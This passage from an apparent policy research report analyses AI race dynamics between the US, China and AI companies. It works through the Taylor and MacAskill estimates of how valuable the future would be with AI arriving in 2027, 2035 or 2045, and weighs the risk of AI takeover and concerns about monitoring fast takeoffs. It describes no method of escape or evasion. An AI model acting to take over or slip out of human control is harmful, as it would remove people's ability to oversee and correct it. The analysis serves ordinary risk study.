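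If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for an agreement to start at the original inspection cost. An agreement could start at half that cost. By Gan's formula, it would last only about five months if chips doubled every six months, but could last about six years if they doubled every four years. These estimates depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence, so they can't be used to predict how long a real treaty would hold.

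His example may also exaggerate the temptation to cheat, because it treats passing the paused leader as a decisive success. In his main case, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause passes the leader but still loses. This is because the leader restarts with far more computing power and finishes takeoff first, at month 39.6. Cheating is worthwhile in that case only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something decisive.

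### When a state would prefer a moratorium

Gan's payoffs make racing the best choice for each country unless someone monitors the other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* whether a state might pause out of self-interest. In their model, two states each either race to superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Losing control of the AI harms each state by C. If a state that raced wins, the chance of losing control is 15 percent.

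Racing improves a state's odds against a rival that pauses. In one of the model's cases, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and both states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. If the states are equally capable, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The next table applies the paper's formulas to this case and to one in which the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

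| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Clear leader | at any C | C above 1.4 |
| Clear follower | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Two evenly matched rivals both race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. In between, each would pause only if it trusted the other to do so. With a clear leader, the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake, if losing control is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad. Above 3.6 both pause, and trust matters little because the leader would pause anyway.

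A clear lead can therefore make a mutual pause more dependable if the follower is sufficiently afraid of losing control of AI. Between equals, a pause depends on trust in a much wider range of circumstances. If the United States and China are level by 2045, each may find it harder to trust the other to pause than in 2027, even if both are more worried about AI.

The thresholds also fall when winning matters less or when the states are less sure how to build superintelligence. With W at 0.7, equally matched states pause together when C is above 0.8, and each pauses whatever the other does when C is above 5.9. In the winner-takes-all case, greater uncertainty lowers the second threshold to 2.2. Someone who doubts that a lead would bring dominance should therefore think a moratorium more feasible.

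But pausing is unusually attractive in this model. A state that pauses can still win, and always does so safely, so two pausing states get superintelligence with no danger and no loss from waiting. A real moratorium would delay cures, might not make AI safe and might end with another race. In the model, each state also chooses only once, and both know how bad a catastrophe would be. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed.

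Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is growing. They point to more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows more concern among experts and the public, and some among officials, but it doesn't establish that any government fears losing control more than losing to its rival.

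The US and Chinese governments began talks on AI in 2026. After their September summit, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

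Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to cover accidents, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks cooperation is difficult because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. None of the reports describes a limit on development or a way to inspect data centres. So the talks are evidence that both governments see some shared danger, but neither has yet shown that it would slow down if the other did.

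### Racing between companies

Companies in one country can push each other to move faster even if no foreign rival is close. In his paper on competing companies, Gan considers three companies that get through takeoff in 18 months when they race. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, takeoff would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent.

The difference arises because a company that delays by a month reduces the danger to all three but counts only a third of the reduction. Delaying also gives its rivals a better chance of winning the market. So it will accept the delay only if a month lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas the three together would accept a reduction of 0.0025. Most of that gap comes from the contest for the market. Adding companies makes the problem worse, shortening takeoff from 27.7 months with two companies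 to 14.6 with four.

The 18-month takeoff is again an assumption. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose that pace, then calculates the 69 months. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the common rule would stretch takeoff to about 48 months. The method fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest makes companies choose them. The model also leaves out what customers lose by waiting, so 69 months isn't an estimate of the best pace for society.

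One company slowing down alone helps less than a rule for all three. If one slows to the pace the rule would set, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve. The company that slowed down would also gain by speeding up again.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competition shifts resources from safety to speed. Once the number of companies passes a certain point, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain how company leaders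 can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions on it.

In the same model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI forward. When there are few companies, it also makes AGI safer when it arrives, because they can do more safety work, but when there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power can therefore delay AGI but make it riskier when it arrives.

Competition can slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a company may hold back to learn from a rival's experience with a risky product. They expect companies to rush when moving first is valuable, and think this is more likely when the companies' systems are similar. If a short lead in takeoff is worth as much as the companies seem to believe, few will choose to wait.

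Companies can also be wrong about how far ahead their rivals are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which others learn of a company's progress only when it releases a product. That delay makes a voluntary slowdown harder to trust, because a company could secretly break its promise.

Amodei called for slower development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. That month six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee, but did not agree to limit their speed. Gan calculates that if the audits led companies to raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Safer companies would race faster, which would cancel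 part of the benefit. Companies are thus willing to discuss restraint and accept some shared duties, but the accord leaves each with the same reasons to hurry.

### Which rivalry matters more at each date

A rule that stretched American takeoff to 69 months would let a foreign follower take the lead, after about 13.6 months in Gan's main case. To be sure of staying ahead, the leader must put at least as much computing power into research as the follower does. The next table applies this condition, assuming that the follower uses half its computing power for research and doesn't slow down.

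| Follower's computing power, relative to the leader's | Longest takeoff that keeps the leader ahead | Months added to an 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (Gan's main case) | 47 months | 29 |
| One seventh | 31 months | 13 |
| One third | 25 months | 7 |
| Half | 22 months | 4 |
| Equal | 18 months | 0 |

In the last four cases, the leader could take a month or two longer and still finish first, but the follower might pass it before then. A longer takeoff also gives the follower more time to cause a catastrophe of its own, so the longest takeoff isn't necessarily the safest. In Gan's main case, if only the leader's research share can change, global risk is lowest with a takeoff of about 38 months.

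In 2027, with seven times China's computing power, American companies could add about a year to takeoff without losing the lead if they all slowed down together. Mainly, their rivalry with each other stops them. This supports the 2023 commenter who thought a race between companies was the more immediate worry. If the ratio fell to three by 2030, as it does in Rhodium Group's scenario with looser controls and fast Chinese growth, the companies could add about seven months.

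If the United States and China have equal computing power in 2045, a rule that slowed only American companies would achieve almost nothing. China would have to slow down too, so the pace of development would depend mainly on the rivalry between the two countries. The US government would still need to be able to restrain American companies, because otherwise it couldn't keep its side of an agreement.

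These comparisons treat each country's computing power as one project. China's chips are divided among dozens of companies, which gives the United States more room to slow down at either date unless the Chinese government pools them. But fear of China can make the race among US companies harder to stop long before China really threatens the US lead. A US government that believes China is weeks behind won't order companies to take an extra year, even if the US lead in computing power is large enough to allow it.

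Measures that ease the rivalry among American companies can intensify the rivalry with China. Gan finds that if American companies published every advance immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. But Chinese companies would read the same papers. In his model of the two countries, the follower already gets most of its progress from copying, so open publication would remove much of the lead that allows the United States to slow down. A legal limit on how much computing power each company may use for research would avoid this, if the government could enforce it.

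## A worked assessment for 2027, 2035 and 2045

In January 2026, Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill estimated how good the long-run future would be if companies or governments fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Their research note, which they call rough, also contains Forethought's odds of an American or Chinese lead at each date. They wrote it to work out which dates people should prepare for. With one more factor, their numbers can also help readers judge whether moving AI from one of these dates to another would do good.

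### The three scenarios

In the 2027 scenario, few industries besides software have adopted much AI, no binding treaty covers it, and the US government has made no major investment in safety research. Better software drives most of the takeoff, so capabilities rise very quickly and one company or government could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

By 2035, AI at least as good as that of early 2026 has had a decade to spread. Investment may have collapsed for a while, and new companies or a government project may have overtaken the leaders of 2026. Takeoff is probably slower than in 2027, and slower still in 2045, partly because late takeoffs are more likely to depend on building more chips. That dependence would help China, which may be better at expanding industrial production. But a slow takeoff may give people time to use large numbers of human-level AI systems for safety work.

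### Four probabilities for each date

Taylor and MacAskill measure the future on a scale from 0, its value if AI takes over, to 1, the best future people could achieve. They assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best one. Supposing that AI does not take over, they estimate the chance of meeting each of four conditions, given that the world has met the ones before it:

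1. No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly all the world's resources in about the next century.
2. No other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, destroys civilisation or badly damages its prospects.
3. Enough people with power have values that would lead them, after careful thought, to something close to the right ones.
4. Those people do think carefully, without fixing their values too early or falling for corrupting ideas, and people with different values manage to strike bargains.

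Multiplying the four probabilities gives the value of the future without a takeover. A fifth is the probability that a world meeting all four conditions reaches a near-best future. The authors had no strong view on how it varies with the date, so they set it to 1 throughout.

| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
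| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Careful thought and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value given in the note | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Value recomputed from the rows above | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

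Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, but the note gives 0.14. Rounding to whole percentages doesn't explain the difference, because the product would still be 0.152 if every input were half a point lower. Taylor may have rounded more coarsely, or the note may contain a mistake. Using the recomputed figures, 2035 is 1.75 times as good as 2045, compared with 1.93 times in the note. The dates still rank in the same order.

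MacAskill's numbers are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because of the third condition. He gives some weight to the idea that people have good enough values only if they are already broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism, the view that one should do the most good for everyone. But whether to prefer one date to another depends on the ratio between their numbers, and a factor that is equally low at both dates doesn't change that ratio.

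### Concentrated power in 2027 and Chinese leadership in 2045

Taylor's reasons for the first row show how the danger changes. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage at 10, 30 and 50 percent for the three dates, and the chance that the United States does at 85, 55 and 35 percent. If China dominates, she thinks extreme concentration of power is about 50 percent likely. If the United States does, the danger is that a small group uses AI to seize power there, and she puts that risk at 22, 10 and 7 percent. The total risk is then:

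- 2027: 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.24
- 2035: 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.21
- 2045: 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.07 = 0.27

Nearly four-fifths of the risk comes from the United States in 2027, but by 2045 more than nine-tenths comes from China. American coups become less likely because a slower takeoff gives others time to notice and resist, and the world is better prepared.

MacAskill reaches similar totals with a different method. He thinks the chance that any country gains a decisive advantage falls from 90 percent in 2027 to 75 percent in 2035 and 60 percent in 2045. Over the same years, he thinks the chance that the United States wins the race to AGI falls from 95 to 80 to 50 percent. He puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 50 percent in China and 10 to 20 percent in the United States, where it depends on the year.

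The first row varies by only a few points, so most of the gap between dates comes from the third and fourth rows. Between 2035 and 2045, Taylor's value falls by 6 percent from the first row and 27 percent from the fourth. MacAskill's largest drop, 30 percent, is in the third row.

The concentration of power and China's role also affect these rows, though less visibly. A world controlled by 100 people meets the first condition, but there is less chance that someone in power has good values than if millions shared it. Taylor thinks this milder concentration is more likely in 2027, because of the fast takeoff, and in 2045, because of a possible Chinese victory. MacAskill thinks good enough values are much more likely if the United States gains the decisive advantage. In the 2027 scenario, leaders may also rush to lock in values that are not quite right.

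For the fourth row, Taylor thinks an open society is most likely in 2035, and for 2045 she worries more about AI spreading ideas that change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about this row. He credits Taylor with the opposing argument that after AGI a society might need state control over information to protect itself from such ideas, and that China would be better placed to impose it.

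Other catastrophes make little difference to the assessment. A later date gives people more years in which to make a biological weapon or start a war, but also more time to prepare defences. Taylor thinks war is more likely in a takeoff of intermediate length than in a sudden or very slow one. In a sudden takeoff, one side may win before the other considers fighting, and in a very slow one, governments have time to negotiate treaties.

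### Adding the risk of AI takeover

All these values assume that AI does not take over. Comparing the dates overall requires multiplying each value by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Forethought gives no figures for that chance, so the results that follow are this report's own calculations based on the note.

Let A be the chance of avoiding a takeover and V the value of the future if people do avoid one. A takeover counts as zero, so the overall value is A × V. Moving AI to an earlier date is an improvement if

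A(earlier) / A(later) > V(later) / V(earlier).

For a move from 2045 to 2035, the right side is 57 percent on Taylor's inputs and 62 percent on MacAskill's. The move is worthwhile as long as the chance of avoiding a takeover stays above that share of its 2045 level. If the chance would be 80 percent in 2045, the move would be worthwhile even if the chance fell to 46 percent on Taylor's inputs, or 49 percent on MacAskill's. Accepting more than 30 extra points of takeover risk to get AI ten years sooner sounds reckless, and it is justified only if the 2045 future is worth that much less than the 2035 one.

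Moving transformative AI from 2035 to 2027 makes the future less valuable even if AI doesn't take over. The move therefore does more good than harm only if it raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by about 31 percent of its 2035 level on Taylor's inputs, or 56 percent on MacAskill's. If that chance is already above 77 percent in 2035 on Taylor's inputs, or 64 percent on MacAskill's, no rise could be large enough, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

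Taylor and MacAskill in fact expect the chance to be lower in 2027, because people will have spent less on safety by then and will know less about it. A fast takeoff also makes it harder to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. They see one advantage in an early date, because the AI systems of 2026 first learn from human writing, which may make them easier to train to act on human values than some later kind of AI. But they still think the risk is quite likely to be lower at later dates.

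The same estimates can therefore be a reason to move AI from 2045 to 2035 and a reason not to move it from 2035 to 2027. Someone who reads only that "earlier AI means more American influence" would miss the case against moving it to 2027.

Forecasts of AI risk by arrival date make the comparison more concrete. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) lists a risk of 50 percent if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28 percent if it arrives in the 2030s, and 16 percent if it arrives between 2040 and 2059. Treating everything else as survival gives these results:

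| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe | 50% | 72% | 84% |
| Overall value on Taylor's inputs | 0.105 | 0.198 | 0.132 |
| Overall value on MacAskill's inputs | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.035 |

The chance in 2035 is 86 percent of the chance in 2045, well above both break-even points. Moving AI from 2045 to 2035 raises the overall value by about 50 percent on Taylor's inputs and 39 percent on MacAskill's. Moving it from 2035 to 2027 roughly halves the value, leaving it below its 2045 level. As in the simple timing models, an action that helps if it brings AI forward by ten years may do harm if it brings AI forward by 18.

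These forecasts are weak evidence. The question won't close until 2125, so no forecaster will live to be rewarded for a good answer. It also concerns AGI, which may come later than the full automation of AI research. And an existential catastrophe may include a permanent dictatorship, which Taylor and MacAskill have already counted under concentration of power.

Individual forecasts vary much more than these averages. In an older online poll on the same question, one participant put the risk at 75 percent for AGI in the 2030s and 50 percent for AGI between 2040 and 2060. On those figures, the chance of survival if AGI arrives in 2035 is half what it is if AGI arrives in 2045, and even the first move does harm. Another participant gave 11 and 8 percent, which makes the risk of takeover almost irrelevant to the choice.

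The scale also gives hardly any weight to people who would die while waiting. For people now alive, Bostrom used a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying. At that rate, with the Metaculus risks and assuming an AI catastrophe kills everyone, a person has a 50 percent chance of living to see AI go well if it arrives in 2027, 59 percent if it arrives in 2035, and 54 percent if it arrives in 2045. So 2035 is best again, this time with no assumption about China. But that rate spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years people have left, and only about 0.8 percent of people actually die each year. At the lower rate, the chances are roughly 50, 68 and 73 percent, and 2045 is best.

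### Shifts of a year

Hardly any action could bring AI forward by ten years, and by late 2026 it was much too late to move its arrival from 2035 to 2027. Most real proposals would shift it by months. A crude way to judge them is to draw straight lines between the values at the three dates. With the Metaculus risks, Taylor's overall value rises by about 0.012 for each year of delay from 2027 to 2035, then falls by about 0.007 a year until 2045.

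Leaving aside dates outside this range, suppose an action brings every possible date forward by one year. The action helps only if the chance that AI research would otherwise be automated before 2035 is below about 36 percent on Taylor's inputs, or about 29 percent on MacAskill's. Greenblatt gives a 50 percent chance by March 2031, so on his forecast the action would do more harm than good. It could do good on the forecast of someone who considers automation before 2035 unlikely.

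An action that affects only the later dates, such as building a chip factory that opens in 2034, doesn't have this problem, though it may also speed up takeoff.

With only three dates, nobody can tell where the best one lies. It might be 2031 or 2040, and the thresholds would then change.

### Testing the assumptions about China

Someone who doubts that Chinese leadership would be worse can start by setting China's risk of extreme concentration equal to the American risk at each date. Taylor's first row then becomes 79, 92 and 94 percent. MacAskill doesn't state his American risk for each year, but his totals imply about 21, 10 and 16 percent. With those figures, his first row becomes 81, 93 and 90 percent.

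This raises the 2045 value by about a quarter on Taylor's inputs and an eighth on MacAskill's. It also raises the 2035 value, so the break-even point for a move from 2045 to 2035 rises only to 63 percent for Taylor and 65 percent for MacAskill. Raising Taylor's American risk to 50 percent, the same as the Chinese risk, instead gives a break-even point of 61 percent.

The test is incomplete, however, because the third and fourth rows also include judgements about China. If these two rows are kept the same in 2045 as in 2035, Taylor's value for 2045 is slightly higher than her value for 2035, and MacAskill's is only 4 percent lower. This second test removes more than is needed to treat the two countries equally, because some of the original drop in these rows comes from concerns unrelated to China, such as Taylor's worry about AI changing people's values. But it shows that the case for moving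 AI from 2045 to 2035 depends almost entirely on the belief that Chinese leadership and the other changes of those ten years would make the future worse.

When China will draw level is just as uncertain. Toby Ord (2026), in *broad timelines*, suggests that by 2035 export controls may have backfired, since China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips. China may also have invaded Taiwan by then and cut off the West's biggest source of chips. The low yields of Chinese chip factories in 2026 make an early Chinese lead less likely, but they are weak evidence about 2035.

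The next table shows the results of changing these assumptions. To justify the move, the chance of avoiding a takeover at the earlier date must be at least the percentage shown of the chance at the later date. A figure above 100 means the chance would have to be higher at the earlier date.

| Assumption | 2045 to 2035, Taylor | 2045 to 2035, MacAskill | 2035 to 2027, Taylor | 2035 to 2027, MacAskill |
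|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note's inputs | 57% | 62% | 131% | 156% |
| Equal risk of extreme concentration in both countries | 63% | 65% | 144% | 164% |
| Equal risk, and the last two rows no worse in 2045 than in 2035 | 102% | 96% | 144% | 164% |
| China draws level ten years later | 100% | 98% | 131% | 156% |
| China draws level by 2035 | 104% | 102% | 72% | 95% |

For "ten years later", the calculation gives 2045 the national odds and last two rows of 2035. For "by 2035", it does the reverse.

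With the Metaculus risks, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe if transformative AI arrives in 2035 is 86 percent of the chance if it arrives in 2045. Moving its arrival from 2045 to 2035 is therefore worthwhile under the first two assumptions and harmful under the other three. It is harmful if China catches up late, because the United States would probably still lead in 2045, and if China catches up early, because 2035 would already be too late to benefit from the American lead.

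An early Chinese rise would instead strengthen the case for moving AI from 2035 to 2027. Taylor's break-even point falls to 72 percent, and the forecasters' figure of 69 percent is just below it. With MacAskill's inputs, the move is still clearly harmful. So someone who believes China will lead by 2035 should worry most about delays in the next few years. Those who expect the American lead to last until 2045 have little strategic reason to hurry.

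Rivals could also reduce the benefit. Suppose the United States brings AI forward from 2045 to 2035, and China responds with extra effort that undoes half the improvement in the national odds and the last two rows. The break-even points rise to about 76 and 78 percent. The move would still be worthwhile at 86 percent, but by a much smaller margin, and a race that added a few points of takeover risk in 2035 could eliminate that margin. If China responded this way, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would have to stay above about 64 percent on Taylor's inputs and 65 percent on MacAskill's, compared with the forecasters' 72 percent.

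### Scenarios and actions

The note compares scenarios and doesn't estimate the effect of making AI arrive sooner. For example, Taylor's estimate of the risk of an American coup is higher for 2027 partly because AI that arrives early is probably easy to improve. Deliberately speeding up AI's arrival wouldn't make it easier to improve.

If the coup risk stayed at its 2035 level of 10 percent after such a push, the break-even point for moving AI from 2035 to 2027 would fall from 131 to 115 percent with Taylor's inputs, and from 156 to 140 percent with MacAskill's. This weakens the objection to the push but doesn't remove it, because the chance of avoiding a takeover would still have to rise even though researchers would have eight fewer years to prepare.

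Some of the other inputs are easier to carry over. For instance, a law that protects against coups takes the same time to pass whether AI is late because it is hard to build or because governments delayed it.

### How fragile the ranking is

Taylor and MacAskill warn readers not to rely on the ranking of the dates. Before doing the exercise, they thought a late arrival would probably be better, because an early one seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds largely because they had underestimated how much more likely Chinese dominance becomes over time. They add that a slightly different model, or "creating these estimates on a different day", could easily have put 2027 first.

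Taylor describes several of her inputs, including those in the last two rows, as "illegible guesses". If those two rows were as high in 2027 as in 2035, the 2027 value would be only 4 percent below the 2035 value on her figures and 6 percent below it on MacAskill's. A small change in the other rows would then be enough to put 2027 above 2035.

Adding takeover risk makes the case against moving AI from 2035 to 2027 more robust than the ranking. With the Metaculus risks, V for 2027 would have to be 44 percent higher than V for 2035 to justify the move. V for 2027 would have to rise from 0.21 to about 0.40 on Taylor's inputs, and from 0.044 to about 0.098 on MacAskill's. A change in her mood from one day to another probably wouldn't produce a difference that large, although an early Chinese rise, which lowers the 2035 value, almost does.

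Replies to the note and to related posts mostly discuss which dates deserve attention. One forum reader thought people neglect 2035 and 2045, perhaps out of social bias. A commenter on *broad timelines* argued that most people should still focus on the next few years. The commenter found it easier to plan for a world that has changed little, and thought that work aimed at early AI stays useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. The commenter also expected early AI to be riskier, leaving more risk that people could reduce. This is a reason to prepare for AI in 2027, but not to make it arrive by then. The commenter took most seriously the counterargument that improving the future beyond avoiding a takeover is important and easier to do if AI comes late, but doubted both claims.

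Delaney's *What timelines to act on* cites the note as earlier work on the question. Delaney thinks people should specialise in different arrival dates, with employees of leading AI companies concentrating on very early ones and high-school students on later ones, even if they agree on the forecast. The choice may also depend on how pessimistic a person is. People should work on theunusually early arrivals if they think AI will probably go well and find that most of the danger lies there, or on late arrivals if they think it will probably go badly and find that most of the hope lies there.

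Under Taylor and MacAskill's rule, using the note's figures, someone who wants to prevent an AI takeover should focus on the 2027 scenario over the 2035 one only if they could reduce the risk by 29 to 54 percent more in it, or about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points for every point they could remove in 2035. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers can do this, but that people who mainly give money may achieve more around 2035, when there will be more good projects to fund. For work that would improve the future if AI doesn't take over, they tentatively favour dates around 2045.

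### A checklist for claims about earlier AI

1. Which milestone does the claim concern, and when would AI reach it without the action? If there is no baseline date, ask for one, with a range around it.
2. How far would the action move that date, and would it move the early and late ends of the range equally? How much of the shift would remain by takeoff?
3. What is the chance of avoiding a takeover at each date? Leave out anything that an early date would reveal about the technology but that the action wouldn't change.
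4. Who would lead at each date, and by how much? Repeat the calculation with China drawing level ten years sooner and ten years later.
5. How much better is one leader than the other, and for whom? Repeat the calculation with the two equally good.
6. What will rival countries and companies do in response, and how much of the expected lead will be left?
7. Does the claim count people who would die while waiting, and how much weight does it give to future generations?
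8. How far could the chance of avoiding a takeover fall before the earlier date became worse? If a plausible change to one input reverses the answer, name that input alongside the verdict.
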